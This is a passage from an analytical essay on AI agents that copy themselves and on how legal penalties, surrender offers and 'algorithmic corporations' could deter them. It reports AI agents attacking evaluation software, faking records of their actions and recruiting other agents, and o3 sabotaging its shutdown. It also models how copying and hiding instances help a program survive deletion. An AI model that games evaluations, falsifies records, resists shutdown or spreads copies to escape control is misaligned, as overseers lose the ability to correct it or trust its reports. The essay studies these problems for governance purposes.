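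Some experiments put the agent that ran them at risk. Several agents volunteered to take down the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If none loaded, the agent had lost its target and would almost certainly fail. METR reports that a coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that there was "NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit".

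Read literally, the reasoning in that message is something like a sum over the group, with one agent's loss set against hundreds of gains. But according to the message, the agent had nothing to lose, so the message is poor evidence of sacrifice.

Let *p* be an agent's chance of passing its own task if it stays out of an experiment, and *q* its chance if it takes part. Suppose the experiment raises the chance of each of *N* other agents by *d*. An agent that cares only about its own task will take part if *q* is greater than *p*, and is indifferent if they are equal. An agent that cares about the total will take part if

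*q* + *Nd* > *p*

A poisoned agent believes that *p* is about 0, so it loses nothing by taking part under either utility function, and it may gain if a successful trick could clear its own record. The two functions predict clearly different choices only when *p* is well above 0. If *p* is 0.3, *q* is 0, and the experiment raises the chances of 700 others by 0.001 each, an agent that values the total takes part because the others gain 0.7 and it loses 0.3, while an agent that cares only about its own task refuses.

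The recruiters were looking for the agents with the least to lose. Suppose that 95 per cent of such agents would volunteer when asked if they cared about the group, and 80 per cent would volunteer even if they didn't. If an observer initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that one of these agents cared about the group, seeing it volunteer should raise that estimate to 54 per cent.

An agent's beliefs matter more here than the facts. METR learned that OpenAI had not switched on the check that the agents feared, so a poisoned agent could have handed in its flag and passed. Under the actual rules of the test, it gave up a chance to pass, but it didn't know that.

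Other evidence more clearly suggests that the agents had some regard for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. METR concluded that these agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Agents also warned newcomers not to look at their flags, which had no obvious benefit for the agents giving the warning.

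Even so, "peers" were not necessarily copies, since the agents came from more than one model and had many different tasks. Some teamed up with agents that had exactly the same task, which they called duplicates, but the larger projects included any agent on the board. If the agents did value their group, they may have counted any agent that was helping as part of it.

OpenAI describes the models' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, OpenAI reports that the agents rarely "gave up" even when a task appeared impossible, which suggests persistence. A persistent agent can use other agents' discoveries, and it may help those agents so that they keep making them. In the first note that OpenAI found, from May, an agent asked others to upload a missing file it needed for its own task, which fits this reading.

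Training may also have played a part. The internal model was trained while an earlier message board was in use. If agents that used the board finished more tasks, training would have strengthened the habit of using it, and the habit could persist even if the model had no preference about who benefits. Neither OpenAI nor METR has shown that this happened.

We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the agent's written reasoning. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes teamwork and sacrifice, so a model can express loyalty without having the corresponding preference. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what caused its answer. They gave models a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations almost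 never mentioned the pattern. An agent's messages to other agents are even weaker evidence, because an agent trying to recruit others writes whatever is likely to persuade them.

METR found that the agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes the private reasoning somewhat more credible, because it suggests the agents weren't writing for an audience, but a sentence of that reasoning still isn't enough to specify a utility function.

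The record also has gaps. METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI systems, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded actions, though METR saw only small tests of the technique. OpenAI also let METR publish at most thirty passages of raw reasoning.

Even with better records, nobody could separate an agent's preferences from its way of planning by observing its behaviour alone. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey includes a theorem that this is impossible even for observers who always choose the simplest explanation. For example, an agent that joins a risky experiment might care about the group and judge the odds correctly, or it might care only about its own score and overestimate the chance that the experiment will save it.

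To narrow the possibilities, a researcher could let agents with a good chance of passing give up that chance for others, and vary whether the others are exact copies, different models or strangers. If agents gave up as much for strangers as for copies, concern for copies would poorly explain what they did in July. METR could not try this on the internal model because it had no access to the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

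## Set and aim a penalty at an agent with copies

A rule-maker has to decide how heavy a penalty should be and which copies should bear it, even though researchers may never learn exactly what a self-copying agent values. A penalty that stops one agent from copying itself can be too light to stop another that values its copies differently.

### Ten instances and a 90 per cent chance of deletion

Suppose a company is thinking of retiring a program. If the program doesn't copy itself, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. It could instead make nine copies, giving ten instances on ten machines. The company announces in advance that it will hunt down any program that does this, and the program knows that the hunt would have a 90 per cent chance of deleting each instance. The deletions are independent, so finding one instance doesn't help the company find the others.

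The rule deters a program that counts only the original's survival, because copying lowers the chance of that from 0.5 to 0.1. It does not deter a program that counts all its surviving instances, because copying raises the expected number from 0.5 to 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. Nor does it deter a program that needs only one survivor. The probability that the company deletes all ten instances is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so copying raises the chance that at least one survives from 0.5 to about 0.65.

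Now suppose all ten instances run on one rented account. The company has a 90 per cent chance of finding the account and deleting all ten, and a 10 per cent chance of missing it and deleting none.

| What the program counts | Stays single | Ten instances, independent deletions | Ten instances, one shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's survival | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The number of survivors | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
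| At least one survivor | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

On average, the company deletes nine out of ten instances in both cases, so the program that adds up survivors is equally willing to copy itself in either case. Extra instances help the program that needs one survivor only if some can survive when others are deleted.

The instances' fates need only be partly linked. Suppose there is a chance *c* that a single search determines what happens to all ten, and that otherwise the deletions are independent. Copying is then worth 0.1*c* + 0.65(1 − *c*), which falls below 0.5 once *c* is above about 27 per cent. A company facing such a program may therefore do better to look for something the instances share, such as a way of paying for their machines, than to search harder for each one.

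If the deletions stay independent, the company has to search very hard indeed.

| What the program counts | Deletion rate that deters ten instances | Deletion rate that deters a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| The original's survival | above 50% | above 50% |
| At least one survivor | above 93.3% | above 99.3% |
| The number of survivors | above 95% | above 99.5% |

The program can also respond to a higher deletion rate by making more copies. At 95 per cent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 40 per cent with ten instances and 51 per cent with fourteen. So a company that announces a deletion rate needs to know how many instances the program could run.

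### An offer to copies that already exist

Suppose the company announced nothing in advance and the program has already copied itself. The company is hunting all ten instances, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being deleted. The company now announces a rule. If all ten instances surrender, it will pick one at random, keep it with probability *q*, and delete the other nine. If any instance refuses, the hunt will continue.

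| What each instance counts | Value of holding out | Value of surrendering | When it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one survivor | 0.65 | *q* | *q* above 0.65 |
| The number of survivors | 1.0 | *q* | Never gains, even at *q* = 1 |
| Its own survival | 0.1 | *q* / 10 | Never gains, even at *q* = 1 |

Before the copying, the program that cared only about the original was the easiest to influence, because any deletion rate above 50 per cent deterred it. If each of its ten instances now cares about its own survival in the same way, they are among the hardest to influence. The program that needs one survivor was much harder to deter before the copying, but it is now the only one of the three that the offer can persuade.

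The order changes because the running copies can no longer get the 50 per cent chance of survival that the single program gave up by copying itself. A selfish program got only a 10 per cent chance in return. The company is now offering one place to ten instances. An instance that needs one survivor values that place in full, whoever gets it, while a selfish instance values only its one-in-ten chance of getting it. Instances that value the total number of survivors already expect one, on average, to survive the hunt, so a guaranteed place gives them nothing extra.

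If all ten still care about the program that ran first, however, the company can promise to keep that one, and they will surrender for any *q* above 0.1. But the company has to know that they care about it, and it may not be able to tell which of the ten identical files it is.

Another option is to make the offer to each instance separately. If each instance that surrenders has an independent 20 per cent chance of being kept, all three kinds do better by surrendering than by holding out. The company then keeps two instances on average, whereas the hunt would have left one. That may still be worthwhile if the company can supervise both and would have lost track of the one left by the hunt.

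The original offer also works only if the company knows how many instances there are. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the instances need at least one of them to survive. If nine surrender while the tenth hides, and the company believes it has them all, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, compared with 0.7 if all ten surrender. If the company knows there were ten, cancels the offer and deletes the nine, only the hidden instance's 0.1 chance of survival remains.

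An agent that foresees a generous offer has more reason to copy itself, which is the usual problem with an amnesty. With *q* at 0.7, copying is worth 0.7 to a program that needs one survivor, compared with 0.5 for staying single. The company can avoid this by raising the deletion rate to 95 per cent, which lowers the value of holding out to 0.40, and offering a *q* of 0.45. That is high enough to make ten existing instances surrender, but too low to make copying worthwhile in the first place.

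### Anna and Betty

A court deciding which program to penalize also has to know which programs care about which others. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave. The problem is worse if the twins are satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, because Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done and give Betty her money so that no court can take it.

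Arbel and colleagues conclude that penalties have to depend on the agents' goals. They say a court should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and punish only Betty, but treat the devoted twins as one agent and punish both. They mention a real case in Brazil in which a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

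In the base game, Betty gains 4 by acting, and a penalty takes 6 from whoever receives it. If she holds back, the payoff is 0 however she counts it.

| What Betty counts | Penalty on Anna | Penalty on Betty | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own result | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| The sum of both results | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| The better of the two results | 4 | 0 | −2 |

If Betty adds the twins' results together, the court can punish either twin, and a mistake about which one acted doesn't weaken deterrence. The court has to punish both only if Betty counts just the better result. "Shared goals" covers both cases, so a court would also need to know which one applies.

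Punishing both twins deters Betty in every row, which is an advantage when nobody knows what she values. But if she cares only about her own result, punishing Anna as well adds no deterrence, and Anna loses 6 for something she neither did nor wanted.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because some models had acted to avoid being shut down. This commitment resembles a surrender offer with a *q* close to 1. Arbel and colleagues point out that it can persuade a model to accept shutdown only if whatever the company preserves shares the model's goals. For example, preserving the weights does not help an instance that cares about finishing its own conversation.

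Arbel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt included the statement that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, because the models may have been reacting to the news that they would never run again, which was in the same sentence.

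### The A-corp

Holding a program's owner liable is often enough. This requires only what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identification, which links each action to a responsible person. But the owner may be bankrupt or abroad, and nobody can check every decision of a program that works unsupervised. Penalizing the program itself requires "thick" identification, which means sorting programs into lasting units with coherent goals.

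Inspecting the programs won't achieve this. In one of their examples, a home assistant assigned to speed up an internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. One program in the group connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, several of the programs no longer exist.

Their solution would give programs a reason to sort themselves. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal entity run by AI programs and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A program would need a secret digital key to act for the A-corp. The holder of the main key could issue limited ones to other programs, such as permission to spend up to $100, and a public registry would let a bank or a shop check these keys. Whatever a program did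 with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't blame a disobedient copy.

The program with the main key would then be careful about sharing it, because a copy with full control and different goals could spend the A-corp's money or expose it to lawsuits. A program can safely share control with exact copies of itself if it wants users to get help no matter which copy provides it, but not if it wants to be the one that helps, because each copy would then want the money for its own work. Some programs would misjudge this, and Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps those programs control to run out of money and disappear. The surviving A-corps would mostly be ones that act like a single agent.

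In the ten-instance example, an A-corp would work like the shared account, because all ten instances would stop if a court emptied it. If the court does so with a probability of 90 per cent, copying is worth only 0.1 to the program that needs one survivor. An A-corp can also deter the program that adds up survivors, provided money is tight. Suppose that program counts total running time and the account can pay for only one machine. Ten instances then get a tenth of the time each, so copying is worth 0.1 instead of 1.0. The A-corp would not deter this program if each copy could earn enough to pay for its own machine.

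Nobody has yet set up an A-corp, so these are predictions based mainly on how human companies behave. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that the human owner could take all the money out as dividends, which would leave the programs with nothing to lose. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might choose to pay the programs a kind of salary to spend on their own goals.

### Objections and replies

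Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can deter a program even if it doesn't feel fear and pain as people do. Their proposal requires only that the program change course when an obstacle gets in the way of a goal, as programs that write software already do. They have also published an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties. Such programs may not respond the same way when they have real assets at stake, but the simulation shows that they can take penalties into account.

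Giving AI agents human motives might make them easier to punish, but Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that an agent that valued its own money might put it ahead of its user's interests, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. An A-corp avoids part of this problem because its programs need money only as a means to other goals. But a program that can't run without money still has a reason to keep it from its owner.

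A program might also behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, and an A-corp would help it collect resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could see and seize the resources it collected this way. They add that a lawful way to pursue its goals would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have their own reasons to oppose it. These replies are convincing only while the courts are stronger than the program, because the threat of seizure will not deter a program that waits until nobody can seize anything from it.

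In response to the worry that A-corps would end up owning much of the economy, they argue that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, probably a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

The article deals only briefly with programs that might set up a new A-corp for every risky job. It argues that registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and points out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. But a program might set up an A-corp in seconds, without the lawyers and staff AT&T needs for each subsidiary, so the size of the fee and the capital would matter a great deal. If an act brings in 4 and a disposable A-corp costs 1 to register, the act loses money only if the A-corp also holds more than 3 that a court is certain to take. The article also says it will discuss single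 catastrophic acts and criminals who switch identities, but its chapter of replies has no separate answer to either.

### An agent that needs no assets

The A-corp depends on the idea that every goal requires resources. A program needs computing power to run, so whoever controls that power has leverage over the program. But a court can take only resources within the law's reach.

A program could avoid the system by running on other people's machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude from experiments at Anthropic that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across poorly secured household devices without human help. Experts who spoke to the technology site Engadget broadly agreed that this could happen soon. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey,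 who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, disputes that the experiments showed full self-copying.

Arbel and colleagues call a copy outside any A-corp "unbanked" and say it would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they can sue. They don't expect the market to be enough, so they also want laws that require AI agents to register and businesses to check registration, with penalties for businesses that don't. These measures would constrain a program that has to buy its computing power. But a program running on a hijacked television box buys nothing from the owner, who may not know it is there, so there is no sale to prohibit.

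Programs that pay their way with illicit money fall between these two cases. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that the need to pay for computing power is the only built-in limit on how far AI agents can multiply, and that some agents will probably pay through crime. Seizing one A-corp's assets would not reach an agent with this kind of income, so investigators would have to trace the money, as they do with human criminals.

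An agent may also have no further need for assets because it has achieved its goal. Suppose a program's only goal is to publish a secret document. Once the document is public, a court can empty the program's A-corp without taking anything the program still needs. The threat of seizure can deter the program only before publication, and only if it expects to need its assets before it can publish. If it can publish in one step from the machine it is already using, the A-corp's bank balance makes no difference.

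### Copies that remember the act

Suppose a program breaches a company's security in March, while it is running alone. In April it makes nine copies of itself, with its memories. In June the rule-maker adopts a penalty for the March breach. All ten programs remember committing the breach, but nine of them didn't exist at the time.

John Locke argued in 1694 that people are responsible for past actions if they are conscious of having done them. By that standard, all ten are guilty. But the copies can't all be the same individual as the March program, because they are different individuals from one another. Philosophers who accept this often say that responsibility doesn't require strict identity, and that a close enough mental connection with the wrongdoer can justify it. Others would hold only the program that ran in March responsible, or none of them.

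The proposal works best when all ten copies still work through the A-corp that acted in March. A court then doesn't have to settle this question, because it takes the penalty from the common account once, regardless of what each copy remembers.

If the copies have moved to a new A-corp, the old one may be empty. Courts can often reverse a transfer of money when its purpose was to cheat creditors, but the program's memory and skills can move without any transfer of money. American courts sometimes hold a new company liable for an old one's debts if it is a mere continuation of the old business, and they could extend that to copies. They would then have to compare the goals of the programs in the two A-corps, and the main attraction of the A-corp was that nobody would need to do this. The registry wouldn't help, because it records keys and owners, not goals.

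*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that a penalty on a whole model would also punish "innocent" instances, while an agent that can clone itself may escape a penalty aimed at one instance. A rule for copies therefore has to specify how large a penalty each one receives. Suppose an agent can pass the gain of 4 to any of its ten instances, but can enjoy it only once.

| Who pays the 6 | Agent counts only the original | Agent adds up all ten | Agent counts its best instance |
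|---|---|---|---|
| The original alone | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| All ten, 0.6 each | 3.4 | −2 | 3.4 |
| All ten, 6 each | −2 | −56 | −2 |

Only the full penalty for every instance deters all three agents, and it does so only if the rule-maker can find every copy. It takes 60 from the group for an act that brought in 4. It also leaves the rule-maker at −30, while punishing one instance leaves it at −12, so the threat is harder to believe unless the rule is binding.

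### Should a copy pay for the original's act?

The argument for penalizing copies is stronger when they know the rule in advance. Suppose a copy knows that it will lose 6 if the original breaks the law, and that it could stop the original by spending 1 on monitoring. It then has good reason to monitor, even if it cares only about itself. Similarly, shareholders lose money when a company is fined for an employee's crime, so they have a reason to want proper supervision.

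A rule adopted in June cannot deter monitoring that took place in March unless the agent expected the rule. It can still affect what the copies do next, but that effect can be harmful. As with the factory's permit, whatever the rule takes away as a penalty for the March monitoring can no longer be used to deter a new offence. If liability depends on remembering the act, a copy has a reason to erase the memory, and investigators would then lose a witness. If liability depends on being a copy, programs have a reason to conceal where they came from.

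A copy that the program made in February, before the break-in, has an even better defence. It didn't commit the break-in, doesn't remember it, and may have had no way to know about it. It might well have done the same in the original's place, since it runs the same code, but criminal courts don't convict people for what they would have done. Taking money from an A-corp that the two programs share is easier to justify, because the court is collecting a debt from common property and doesn't have to blame the February copy.

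The rule-maker can get more from the copies by making the penalty depend on what they do after June. It could spare any copy that reports the original and penalize those that stay silent. Suppose a copy loses time worth 1 by reporting, and its report leads to a penalty of 6 for the original. A copy that cares only about itself ignores the 6 and will report if the penalty for silence is more than 1. Selfish copies are therefore easy to turn against the original, even though no surrender offer to the whole group could persuade them.

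A copy that adds up everyone's results counts a total loss of 7 if it reports, but only 6, all it has, if it stays silent. It will therefore stay silent to protect the original unless it thinks the rule-maker has more than a one-in-six chance of catching the original anyway. That chance matters because part of the loss from reporting would then happen even if the copy stayed silent.
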